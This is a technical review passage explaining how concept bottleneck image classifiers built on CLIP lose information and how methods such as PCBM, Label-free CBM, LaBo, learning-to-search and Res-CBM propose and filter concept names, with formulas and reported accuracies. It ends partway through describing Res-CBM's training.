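# Naming what a concept bottleneck misses, using CLIP and lists of candidate concepts

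## Concept bottlenecks and the information they leave out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. It first scores a list of named concepts in the image, such as "red" or "thorns", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can read the scores, find the ones that drove a prediction and correct any that are wrong. However, the prediction cannot use information missing from the list. Since 2022, researchers have built methods that look for the missing information and try to name it, mostly using CLIP, a pair of neural networks that maps images and text into a shared space.

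In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and defined it by the condition that the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts. One of their tasks used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. If the model misjudges the wing colour, a user can overwrite that value and see whether the predicted species changes.

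A smaller example shows both the appeal and the weakness of a concept bottleneck. Suppose a model has three concepts, and a photograph of a red rose scores 0.9 for "flower", 0.8 for "red" and 0.7 for "thorns". The class "rose" weights these scores by 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 3.1. The class "tulip" weights them by 1, 1 and −2, for a total of 0.3, so the model predicts "rose" because of the thorns. If "thorns" is removed from the list, both classes total 1.7. Retraining the weights does not help, because a red rose and a red tulip now produce the same scores, and a classifier that sees only those scores cannot distinguish them.

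How much accuracy a bottleneck loses therefore depends on the list of concepts. Koh and colleagues also graded knee x-rays for arthritis through a bottleneck of ten clinical variables that radiologists use to assign the grade. The best bottleneck models had a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, where the attributes describe a species less fully, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

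### Concept scores from CLIP

These early models needed people to label every concept in the training images. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, count this expense as the main obstacle to using the models at scale. CLIP removes most of it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both encoders output vectors with the same number of dimensions. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. After training, the vector for the word "thorns" should match photographs of thorny plants better than photographs of smooth ones, although nobody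 labelled thorns in any image.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this property to turn an existing network into a CBM without retraining it. Their model, the post-hoc CBM or PCBM, needs only a concept bank, meaning a list of concepts with a vector for each. With CLIP, the text encoder supplies the vectors. Stack them as the rows of a matrix W, each scaled to length one, and let f be the image's vector. The concept scores are then

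c = W·f

Each entry of c is the dot product of the image vector with one concept's vector, so it grows as the image points more in that concept's direction. A linear classifier on top turns the scores into one number per class:

y = A·c + b

Here A holds a weight for every pair of class and concept, and b is a constant for each class. Training fits only A and b, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero so that a person can read the rest. In a PCBM for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the model relied on "flower", "thorns" and "red" to identify the class "rose". The concept scores are only as good as CLIP's representation of each concept's name, and the same researchers warn that CLIP represents everyday visual terms well but specialist ones, such as the "blue whitish veil" of dermatology, less reliably. Because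 the scores are continuous, they can also carry class information that the concept's name does not express, a problem known as leakage.

The natural yardstick for accuracy is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on f:

y = B·f + b

Substituting the concept scores into the CBM gives y = A·W·f + b, which has the same form as the probe. The only difference is that the probe can use any matrix B, while each row of the CBM's matrix, A·W, must be a weighted sum of concept vectors. CLIP-RN50, the version of CLIP used in many of these experiments, produces vectors with 1,024 entries. A bank of 440 concepts spans at most 440 independent directions, which leaves at least 584 along which an image's vector can change without affecting any concept score. Some of those directions may be irrelevant to the task, but the CBM loses any that help separate the classes.

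### Completeness and the accuracy gap

Completeness is the degree to which a concept bank holds the information that the task needs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a number:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The first term is the best accuracy that any mapping from the concept scores can reach when its output passes through the rest of the original model. Completeness is 0 if that accuracy is no better than guessing and 1 if it matches the full model's accuracy.

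Yeh and colleagues use an extreme case to show why completeness has to be measured for the bank as a whole. Each of m concepts is present or absent with equal probability, and the label records whether the number present is odd. With all m concepts, completeness is 1. If any one is missing, it is 0, because the remaining m − 1 predict the label no better than chance. Real image classes rarely depend on concepts in this way, but the example shows a risk for any method that adds concepts one at a time, because a concept can look worthless until the others it must be combined with are in the bank.

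Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the gap on CIFAR-100 with CLIP-RN50. A PCBM with 440 concepts reached 53.8% accuracy, and a linear probe on the same image vectors reached 70.0%. Chance accuracy is 1%, so the concept bank's completeness is roughly 0.77. The true value could be higher, because completeness is defined by the best possible mapping, and a sparse linear classifier may be less accurate than that.

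Shang and colleagues point out that a bank with at least as many independent concept vectors as f has entries loses no information, because a linear map can recover f from the scores. Yet when they enlarged the PCBM's bank to 1,175 concepts, more than the 1,024 entries of f, accuracy rose only to 54.5%. Related words have similar vectors, and the penalty on the weights discourages the precise combinations of many concepts needed to distinguish them. Part of the 16-point gap may therefore come from the limits on the classifier, and the rest from missing concepts.

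The size of the gap also varies between experiments. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same type of CLIP encoder with 527 concepts and reported 60.0% for the PCBM and 70.1% for the probe. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) used a larger CLIP model, fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes to the image, and reported 66.0% for the PCBM and 66.7% for the probe. The accuracy gap thus depends on the encoder, concept bank and training procedure, and a method that closes most of it in one setting may have little to close in another.

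### Restoring accuracy with an unnamed layer

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a direct repair, the hybrid post-hoc CBM or PCBM-h. They first train the PCBM and freeze it. Then they add a second linear layer, R, which takes the image vector itself as input, and train it to correct the errors that the concepts leave:

y = A·W·f + R·f + b

In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, adding the residual term R·f raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.8% to 66.8%. This works so well because the sum equals (A·W + R)·f + b, and since R can be any matrix, so can A·W + R. A PCBM-h can therefore represent exactly the same classifiers as a linear probe, whatever the concept bank contains. A bank of irrelevant words would allow the same accuracy, so the high accuracy of a PCBM-h is not evidence that its concepts are good.

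The unnamed layer also breaks the condition that defined the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had already noted that if a model feeds both the concepts and the raw input to the classifier, a user cannot intervene on one concept in isolation, because the same information may also reach the classifier through the raw input. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the effect of such a connection as "reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint". A net gain of 13 percentage points on CIFAR-100 means that the unnamed layer changes the answer for at least 13 of every 100 test images. For those images, the concept scores and their weights support a different class from the one the model outputs.

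Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how this affects editing. They trained classifiers on images with a misleading cue. In one scenario, every table in the training images appeared with a dog, and the test images showed tables without one. They then deleted the weight of "dog" for the class "table" and rescaled the other weights, a repair that a concept model should make easy. Over ten such scenarios, the edit raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the PCBM and by 5.8 points in the PCBM-h, where information about the dog could remain in R.

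A PCBM-h still gives a partial explanation, which is often useful. The same researchers found that on CIFAR-100 the extra layer mostly changed predictions in which the PCBM had low confidence, and left confident ones alone. In their user study, 30 people chose which concepts to delete in nine scenarios, which improved the PCBM by 9.9 points and the PCBM-h by 9.4. However, a PCBM-h does not explain what R contributes, and R contributes most where the concept bank is weakest.

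### Three meanings of "the residual"

R supplies the information that the task needs and the current bank does not capture, which the literature loosely calls the residual. A method must represent this information in some concrete form before naming it, and researchers have used the word "residual" for three different objects.

Shang and colleagues replace the unrestricted layer R with a small set of trainable vectors, learned alongside the concept bank. These vectors are the rows of a matrix U, and each is treated as a concept whose name is unknown. The prediction becomes y = A·W·f + V·U·f + b, where V holds the class weights of the new vectors. They used 15 such vectors for CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues add a branch of the same form when a deployed model is given images unlike those it was trained on. In the flower example, training might produce a vector that responds to thorns and so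 matches roses but not tulips, but nothing would indicate that it responds to thorns. Such a vector is a residual direction, and the naming problem is to find the word that fits it.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, start instead from a classifier that already works. For each class it has a weight vector v, and they approximate v by a weighted sum of the concept vectors t₁ to t_k. The residual is the part that this sum cannot reconstruct:

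R_class = v − (α₁t₁ + … + α_k t_k)

The weights α come from a least-squares fit, so the leftover vector is at right angles to every concept vector in the bank. For "rose", it would contain whatever the classifier uses to recognise roses beyond "flower" and "red". Tan and colleagues interpret it as an encoding of the missing concepts. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the vector may also contain quirks of training that correspond to no concept. Its length is also a poor guide to its importance, because even a long leftover vector hardly affects accuracy if images vary little in its direction.

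In statistics, a residual is the difference between an observed outcome and a model's prediction. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) use residuals in this sense in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. When the outcome is a number, they fit a model on the current concepts, then look for key phrases from descriptions of the examples that are associated with the model's errors. When the outcome is a class, they fit a model on the key phrases and current concepts together and see which phrases add predictive power. In the flower example, they would look for what the descriptions of roses mistaken for tulips have in common. This approach needs no vector for the missing concept, so it also applies to clinical notes and other data that CLIP can't handle.

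These forms of the residual can differ. A model that fits every training label leaves no unexplained outcomes, but its concept bank may still fail to reconstruct large parts of a separately trained classifier's weights. Learned vectors depend on the labels and the random initial values, and different sets of vectors can correct the same errors. A name that suits one form of the residual may therefore describe another poorly.

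### Proposing names and scoring them

Whatever form the residual takes, naming it requires proposing candidate concepts, then scoring them and keeping the best. The candidates may come from a language model, a knowledge graph or a fixed vocabulary. Tan and colleagues take a large list of phrases and pick the one whose CLIP vector is closest in direction to the leftover weights. Feng and colleagues ask a language model for candidates based on part of the data, then use the rest to decide whether a candidate should replace an existing concept.

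Ranking candidates by similarity to a residual direction finds words that CLIP places near the missing information, but these words may not improve any prediction. Ranking by fit to the data finds words whose scores do improve predictions, though the words may not describe what those scores measure. Neither method can make up for a poor list of candidates. If "thorns" is absent, a similarity ranking will still put some other word first, perhaps "stem" or "garden". Tan and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that countless combinations of vectors could reconstruct the same leftover weights, and most of them mean nothing to a person. Restricting the search to words guarantees a readable answer, but it can still return the wrong word.

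## Building and filtering lists of candidate names

The source of the candidate list matters as much as the method used to search it. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers switched from knowledge graphs to language models as the source of candidates and developed rules for discarding bad ones. They used these lists to fill a whole concept bank at once, not to repair an existing one.

### Three sources of candidates

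The early post-hoc CBMs took their concept names from ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph that stores everyday facts as relations between words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class and collected every concept linked to it by one of five relations: hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty or MadeOf. These included "whiskers" and "sharp claws" for "cat", "bumper" for "truck", and the broader category "canine" for "dog". This produced 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, where the model reached the 60.0% accuracy mentioned earlier. A bank of 170 concepts learned from labelled images had reached 52.0%. The ConceptNet bank was larger and more closely related to the task, and its vectors came from CLIP's text encoder, so the comparison does not show which of these differences raised accuracy.

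ConceptNet works best for common single words. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had to split class names such as "great white shark" into single words and look up each one. Even this failed for the 200 species in CUB, the bird dataset described earlier, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names such as "Groove billed Ani". The model classified 2.2% of the bird images correctly with ConceptNet concepts and 74.3% with concepts from the language model GPT-3. On four other datasets, GPT-3's advantage was between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points.

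Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) also used GPT-3 for LaBo, the model in *Language in a Bottle*. In both methods, the candidates are GPT-3's answers to questions about each class. The list is therefore specific to the task, but it contains only what GPT-3 generates when given a class name.

A fixed vocabulary avoids that dependence because it is a long list of words or phrases drawn up without reference to the classes, so the same list can be used for any task. Shang and colleagues, for example, take their candidates from scene graphs, which record the objects in photographs and the relations between them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts to classify images from datasets on which its model was not trained. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model reached 66.1%, against 75.3%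 for CLIP itself. On the birds it reached only 36.3%, against 62.3% for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack the attributes that distinguish one bird species from another.

### Label-free CBM: prompts and filters

Label-free CBM, the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, starts with three GPT-3 prompts about each class, which ask for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses, meaning the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two worked examples to show the expected format, and the researchers run it twice because the answers vary. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 lists features such as "flippers" and "a diving tank". The prompt about surroundings is meant to bring in context, so the list for a fish may include a pond or a net. Such concepts can raise accuracy, but they describe where the object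 is usually photographed rather than the object itself. For the birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about features.

The combined answers form a long, noisy list, which five filters then shorten. The table shows what the filters did to the CIFAR-10 list, which began with 177 concepts.

| Filter | What it removes | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Anything longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
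| Similarity to a class | Text similarity above 0.85 to any class name | "a plane", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Text similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list | "a street", because "a road" is there | 154 |
| Weak activation | Average CLIP score of the five best-matching images below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "long legs" | 147 |
| Poor fit | Similarity below 0.45 between the trained unit and CLIP's scores | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

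The length filter keeps the concepts simple. The second filter prevents circular explanations, in which the model recognises a cat because the image contains "a cat". For this filter and the next, Oikarinen and colleagues measure text similarity by combining CLIP's text encoder with a general sentence encoder. The first reflects how visually alike two phrases are, and the second how alike they are in meaning.

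The weak-activation filter removes concepts that CLIP does not detect in the training images, since a model cannot learn to detect something that never appears. Its threshold is the only one that changes with the dataset. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for the birds and 0.28 for ImageNet. CLIP responds less strongly to the small, low-resolution CIFAR images, so a higher threshold would delete too many concepts. Even at 0.25, the filter removed "legs" and "long legs" from the candidates for a dataset that includes deer and horses, because CLIP's scores for them were too low. Such a filter can therefore delete a correct and useful name because the scoring model scores it too low.

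The filters have little effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was 86.3% accurate with all five and 86.6% with none. On ImageNet, they cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. Switching off any one filter changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, except for the duplicates filter, without which training did not reach the intended sparsity. The filters are useful because they make the model easier to read. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" also had a small positive weight. With the filters, the largest weights included "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

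Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of the thresholds by trial and error, looking for explanations that seemed useful. Later researchers kept the method and adjusted the thresholds. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to medical images, with candidates from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on such images. It limits concepts to 50 characters, sets the similarity limit at 0.9 for both class names and duplicates, and requires a concept to score at least 0.2 on some training image. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends the requests for features and surroundings to GPT-4 and keeps the 30-character limit.

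### Fitting the concept layer to CLIP's scores

In a PCBM that uses CLIP, the rows of the matrix W are text vectors, so the image vector f must also come from CLIP. Label-free CBM removes this restriction by learning W, so f can come from any image network. Training adjusts W until each entry of c = W·f behaves like CLIP's score for one concept.

To do this, Oikarinen and colleagues first compute CLIP's score for every pair of training image and concept. For a given concept, let p be the list of CLIP's scores across all the training images, and let q be the list of outputs from the corresponding unit in the new layer. They shift and scale both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cube every entry and take the cosine similarity:

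similarity(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Training maximises the sum of these similarities over all concepts. Cubing the scores makes the measure depend mainly on the images with the most extreme scores. If one image is two standard deviations above the mean and another is half a standard deviation above it, their cubed values are 8 and 0.125, so the ratio between them grows from 4 to 64. This suits a concept such as "thorns", which is clearly visible in a few images and absent from most, because small differences among the thornless images barely affect the measure.

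As a fifth filter, the researchers compute the same similarity on validation images after training and delete every concept below 0.45. This checks whether a unit has reproduced CLIP's scores, not whether those scores are right. If CLIP gives high scores for "thorns" to any photograph of a rose, a unit that does the same passes. Later researchers tested how well such scores agree with experts' labels.

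The last step trains the classifier, y = A·c + b, while W stays fixed. The quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ · [(1 − α) · ½‖A‖ + α · Σ|A_ij|]

where the classification error is the usual cross-entropy loss and ‖A‖ measures the overall size of the weights. With α = 0.99, nearly all of the penalty falls on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set λ so that each class keeps between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. A person can read that many, although the ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts in total.

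The ImageNet model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 65.1%, compared with 70.1% for a linear probe. Removing the sparsity penalty, which limits the number of weights, raised accuracy to 74.1% on ImageNet and 67.9% on CIFAR-100, so the penalty caused about half of the shortfall on each dataset. The rest came from the concept layer, which may lack concepts or represent the ones it has imperfectly.

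In a user study, crowdworkers judged whether the name of each of the 4,505 ImageNet units matched the ten images on which the unit was most active. They said it matched in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for the original network's neurons, which were named by an automatic labelling tool. Because the study used only these top images, it does not show what a unit measures on the many images with middling scores, which also affect predictions.

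### LaBo: choosing a varied and distinctive subset

Label-free CBM keeps every candidate that passes the filters. Yang and colleagues instead generate far more candidates than they need and search for the best subset. They collect 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, using five prompts about what the class looks like, its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. A smaller language model, fine-tuned on 500 annotated sentences, then splits GPT-3's sentences into short phrases. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

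Class names can cause problems in both the prompts and GPT-3's answers. If the prompt gives only the flower's name, "bishop of Llandaff", GPT-3 describes a bishop, so Yang and colleagues add the word "flower" to the prompt. In the answers, they replace any class name with a general term, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". They also delete phrases that contain all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake".

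For each class, they then choose k concepts, usually 50, from the class's candidates S. The chosen set C should maximise

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max cos(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts c and measures their discriminability. The second measures coverage by adding up, for every candidate s in S, the cosine similarity to the closest chosen concept. The constants α and β weight the two sums, and Yang and colleagues tune them separately for each dataset.

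Discriminability is high when a concept matches the images of a few classes much better than the rest. To compute it, they average CLIP's score for the concept over the training images of each class y, then divide by the total over all classes. This gives shares p(y|c) that sum to 1. The score is their negative entropy:

D(c) = Σ p(y|c) · log p(y|c)

Suppose the classes are rose, tulip and daisy, and the shares for "thorns" are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then D is −0.64. If "green stem" has equal shares of one third, its D is −1.10, so "thorns" scores higher. (Real CLIP scores differ much less between classes.) D measures only how concentrated the shares are, so a candidate from the list for "rose" would score just as well if it mainly matched tulips. LaBo relies on GPT-3 to propose concepts that fit the class.

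Coverage prevents the chosen concepts from all describing the same feature. If "thorns" is already in C, then "sharp thorns" adds almost nothing, because every candidate near it already has a close match. "Velvety petals" adds more, because the candidates about petals don't yet have one. These diminishing returns make the objective submodular, which means that adding a concept to a set never helps more than adding it to one of its subsets. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining concept at each step, comes within a constant factor of the best possible value if the objective is submodular and never decreases as the set grows. Since D is never positive, the objective strictly meets this condition only after a constant is added to every D, but this does not change which concepts the search picks.

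Yang and colleagues compared five methods of selecting concepts on 11 datasets, with different amounts of training data. With one training image per class, the full objective gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, discriminability alone 61.0%, coverage alone 59.7% and random selection 59.2%. Taking the concepts with the highest average CLIP score for the class gave 54.6%, worse than random selection. With all the training data, all five methods scored between 84.9% and 85.7%.

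LaBo also came close to the linear probe when trained on all the data, averaging 85.7% accuracy over the 11 datasets against the probe's 87.4%. With one image per class, it was well ahead, at 63.4% against 51.7%. LaBo starts training with higher weights for the class-concept pairs that GPT-3 supplied, which makes up for missing examples when there is little data. On CIFAR-100, with the CLIP-RN50 encoder used in the comparisons above, LaBo reached 69.1%, one point below the probe, so a residual method would have almost no accuracy gap to close.

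Still, LaBo could reach high accuracy with poor concepts. It scored 99.4% on a dataset of 102 flower types, but its three highest-weighted concepts for the Barberton daisy were that the flower belongs to the daisy family, that it is named after the city of Barberton, and that its scientific name is that of the common dandelion. The first two are not visible in a photograph, and the third is false. The source of the text also made little difference once there was enough training data. On ImageNet, concepts from GPT-3, Wikipedia sentences and dictionary definitions all gave accuracies between 83.9% and 84.1%.

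A human evaluation showed another drawback of the selection objective. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept and marked the ones it described. Across the 11 datasets, they marked 14.1% of the images for concepts chosen by the full objective, and 22.5% for concepts chosen at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the objective favours specific, composite descriptions, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. The low figures were partly due to the CIFAR images, which were too small for annotators to judge easily. But selecting names by how well their scores separate the classes can still favour names that don't describe the top-ranked images.

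### Learning-to-search: finding vectors first and names second

LaBo uses 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for the 200 bird species. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang et al., 2023) tested whether the content of such long lists matters, by replacing GPT-3's attributes (the paper's word for concepts) with nonsense phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, nonsense reached 64.8% accuracy on the birds and GPT-3's attributes reached 67.6%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.4% and 77.6%. With only four of either, nonsense did clearly worse, at 2.4% against 13.0% on the birds and 10.2% against 16.1% on CIFAR-100.

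Their explanation is algebraic. The image vectors in these experiments have 512 entries, and the text vectors of random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a bottleneck of 512 such phrases loses almost no information, whatever the phrases mean. High accuracy with a long list is therefore weak evidence for the names on it. A short list is a stricter test because a few scores cannot preserve all the information in the image vector.

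Yan and colleagues therefore look for a small set of K attributes that classify well together. Trying every combination would take too long, so their learning-to-search method works in three steps.

1. Train K vectors, e₁ to e_K, as if they were concept vectors. A linear classifier predicts the class from the image's scores on these vectors, and training adjusts the vectors and the classifier together.
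2. During this training, penalise vectors that stray from the region of the embedding space that contains the text vectors of the attributes.
3. Replace each trained vector by the attribute whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping attributes already taken. Then fit the classifier again, using the scores of the actual attributes.

The second step is necessary because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space. A vector trained only to classify images may end up far from every text vector, and its nearest attribute would then be a poor substitute. The penalty uses the Mahalanobis distance:

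d(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the attributes' text vectors and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance divides each displacement from the mean by the spread in that direction, so moving a vector away from the mean adds little to the distance where the attributes differ widely and much more where they are alike. The total loss is the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the K distances. The penalty draws the vectors towards the attributes as a group, not towards any particular one, so a vector may not closely match any attribute.

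The table compares the resulting accuracies (in per cent) with those of two simpler ways to pick K attributes from the same pool. K-means groups the attributes' text vectors into K clusters and takes the attribute nearest the centre of each.

| Selection method | Birds, K = 8 | Birds, K = 16 | Birds, K = 32 | CIFAR-100, K = 8 | CIFAR-100, K = 16 | CIFAR-100, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
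| Learning-to-search | 31.7 | 48.6 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 52.2 | 66.3 |
| K-means | 16.8 | 21.0 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 45.3 | 64.4 |
| Random choice | 7.0 | 26.0 | 40.6 | 28.1 | 47.1 | 64.3 |

On the bird dataset, learning-to-search with 32 attributes was almost twice as accurate as K-means. K-means uses only the text and picks phrases that differ from one another, while learning-to-search uses the class labels to find phrases that separate the species. On CIFAR-100, learning-to-search's advantage fell from 9 points at K = 8 to 2 points at K = 32. The 100 classes range from furniture to whales, so almost any varied set of attributes distinguishes many of them.

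LaBo needs at least one concept per class, so the two methods can be compared only when there are at least as many attributes as classes. With 200 attributes on the birds, learning-to-search reached 63.9% and LaBo 60.9%. With 100 attributes on CIFAR-100, both reached 75.1%. The bigger advantage of learning-to-search is that it can use fewer attributes. With 32 for all 200 bird species, it came within a percentage point of LaBo with 200.

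The penalty helped less than the method's description suggests. The bird results for K = 8 and K = 16 in the table match those Yan and colleagues report for training without the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy was slightly lower, at 30.8% and 47.9%. At K = 32, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.3%.

The selected names are easier to read than a list of 10,000, but some are redundant or fit few classes. The 32 attributes for birds include both "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". They also include "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", which makes little sense for most of the 200 species. In a human evaluation on CIFAR-10, workers preferred the learned sets of four attributes to random ones in 31.6% of comparisons, preferred the random ones in 19.0%, and saw no difference in 49.4%.

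Learning-to-search introduced the approach of learning a useful direction from the data and then looking for the closest word, which several residual methods later adopted. However, it learns a complete bank from scratch and discards whatever the chosen words fail to capture. When a trained vector has no close match in the pool, the only sign is lower accuracy.

### Invalid names and unstable lists

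Some candidates that survive the filters cannot describe an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the filtered bird vocabularies that earlier researchers used. The list for Label-free CBM included "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. LaBo's list included "song is a trill" and a phrase about the painter Grandma Moses. VLG-CBM, a later model that checks concepts with an object detector, had "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" in its vocabulary.

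"Loud, rasping voice" could survive the filters because none of the five rules tests whether a property is visible. The phrase has fewer than 30 characters, does not resemble a species name, and evidently received a high enough CLIP score on some photographs. CLIP may have learned to associate it with certain birds from captions that mention their calls. The corresponding unit can then reproduce CLIP's scores and pass the last filter too. The model ends up with a unit that is named after a sound but responds to some visual feature of noisy birds, perhaps their shape or colour, which is a clear case of leakage.

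Such entries are a minority. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to review the most heavily weighted concepts in LaBo. The annotators marked 4.8% as non-visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and found words they did not know in 10.2%. These figures are averages over 11 datasets, and the flower example shows that the rates can be higher for a specialised dataset. A faulty concept with a large weight also does more harm than its share of the list suggests.

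The lists also change from one run to the next. Shi and colleagues ran the prompts and filters of Label-free CBM five times on CIFAR-100, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. A run produced an average of 26.4 concepts per class, of which 17.5 survived the filters. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they matched concepts one to one if the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors exceeded 0.75, then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists together. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.48, on a scale from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same content.

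For two lists of equal length, a ratio of 0.48 means that about 65% of the concepts in each have a counterpart in the other, so roughly a third of the vocabulary depends on the run. The threshold of 0.75 is generous, because Label-free CBM treats two phrases as duplicates only above 0.9. The share of near-identical concepts must therefore be lower than 65%.

These changes barely affect accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet list a second time, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list. Yet the concepts behind individual predictions, and their weights, could differ considerably. Two people who follow the same procedure may get equally accurate models that explain the same image in different words. Both explanations may be right, since an image can have several correct descriptions, but we can't use accuracy to decide which words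 belong in the bank when different words give equally accurate models.

### What filtering cannot reveal

Every rule described so far removes or selects entries from an existing list. If GPT-3 never mentions thorns when asked about roses, none of the filters can add the word, and the classifier has to work without it. LaBo's coverage term does not help either, because it measures how well the chosen concepts represent the other candidates rather than the images. A subset can therefore score highly on coverage even if the whole candidate list omits an essential feature.

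Oikarinen and colleagues examined the mistakes of their ImageNet model and found that, in some cases, the bank had no concept that could separate the two classes. For example, the model confused a barn spider with a European garden spider. They also note that telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. They acknowledge that GPT-3 may miss important concepts and suggest that automatic generation would work best alongside a human expert.

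Shi and colleagues trained their model on random subsets of its vocabulary, and their results show how overall accuracy can reveal a gap in the list. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off well before the full list was used, at 81.5% with 3,000 concepts and 81.7% with all 4,751. On the birds, it was still rising steeply at the end, from 65.5% with 200 concepts to 72.4% with 300 and 76.5% with all 370. This suggests that more bird concepts would have helped, but not which ones.

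A language model that receives only class names has no information about which classes the current bank confuses, so generating a longer list from the same prompts may just repeat features it already listed. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that new concepts could often fix the errors caused by gaps in the bank, but they did not pursue this because it would have meant retraining both the concept layer and the classifier. It would also have required working out which concepts to add, and that search has to start from the information the bank fails to capture.

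## Res-CBM: turning learned residual vectors into words

The Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Model, or Res-CBM, uses the errors that the current concept bank leaves to find new concepts. Shang and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2024. They first add a few unnamed, trainable vectors to the bank to raise accuracy. They then replace all of these vectors, one at a time, with new ones trained to stay close to real words. The method can extend any list of concepts, including those that Label-free CBM and LaBo produce.

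### Two lists of single words

Res-CBM starts with a base bank of concepts and takes new names from a candidate bank. Shang and colleagues want both banks to contain simple words, because words such as "small", "black", "insect" and "leg" can be recombined to describe many classes, while a phrase such as "small, black insect with six legs" fits few. They also avoid terms such as "amphibians" and "perennial", which people find harder to understand and CLIP may not score reliably.

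The candidates are the nouns and adjectives in the scene graphs of Visual Genome, a set of photographs that crowdworkers annotated. People chose these words to describe pictures, so the words probably also appear in the captions used to train CLIP.

The base bank combines a general library of concepts from earlier interpretability research with the words that ConceptNet links to the class names, through the same five relations as in the PCBM. A word from either source enters the base bank only if it is also a candidate:

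base bank = (general ∩ candidates) ∪ (class-related ∩ candidates)

This gives 237 words for CIFAR-10 and 372 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 count is lower than the PCBM's 440, even with the general library included, because many of the words ConceptNet returns are not on the scene-graph list. The 200 bird species get only 177 words, fewer than one per species.

### Adding vectors without names

The first stage adds D unnamed vectors, the rows of U in the model described earlier, and starts them at random values. The prediction is y = A·W·f + V·U·f + b, where A and V hold the class weights of the named concepts and the unnamed vectors. For every batch of training images, Shang and colleagues update the model in two passes:

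1. Predict the class from the named concepts alone, and adjust A to reduce the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the weights.
2. Freeze A, predict the class from both terms, and adjust only U and V.

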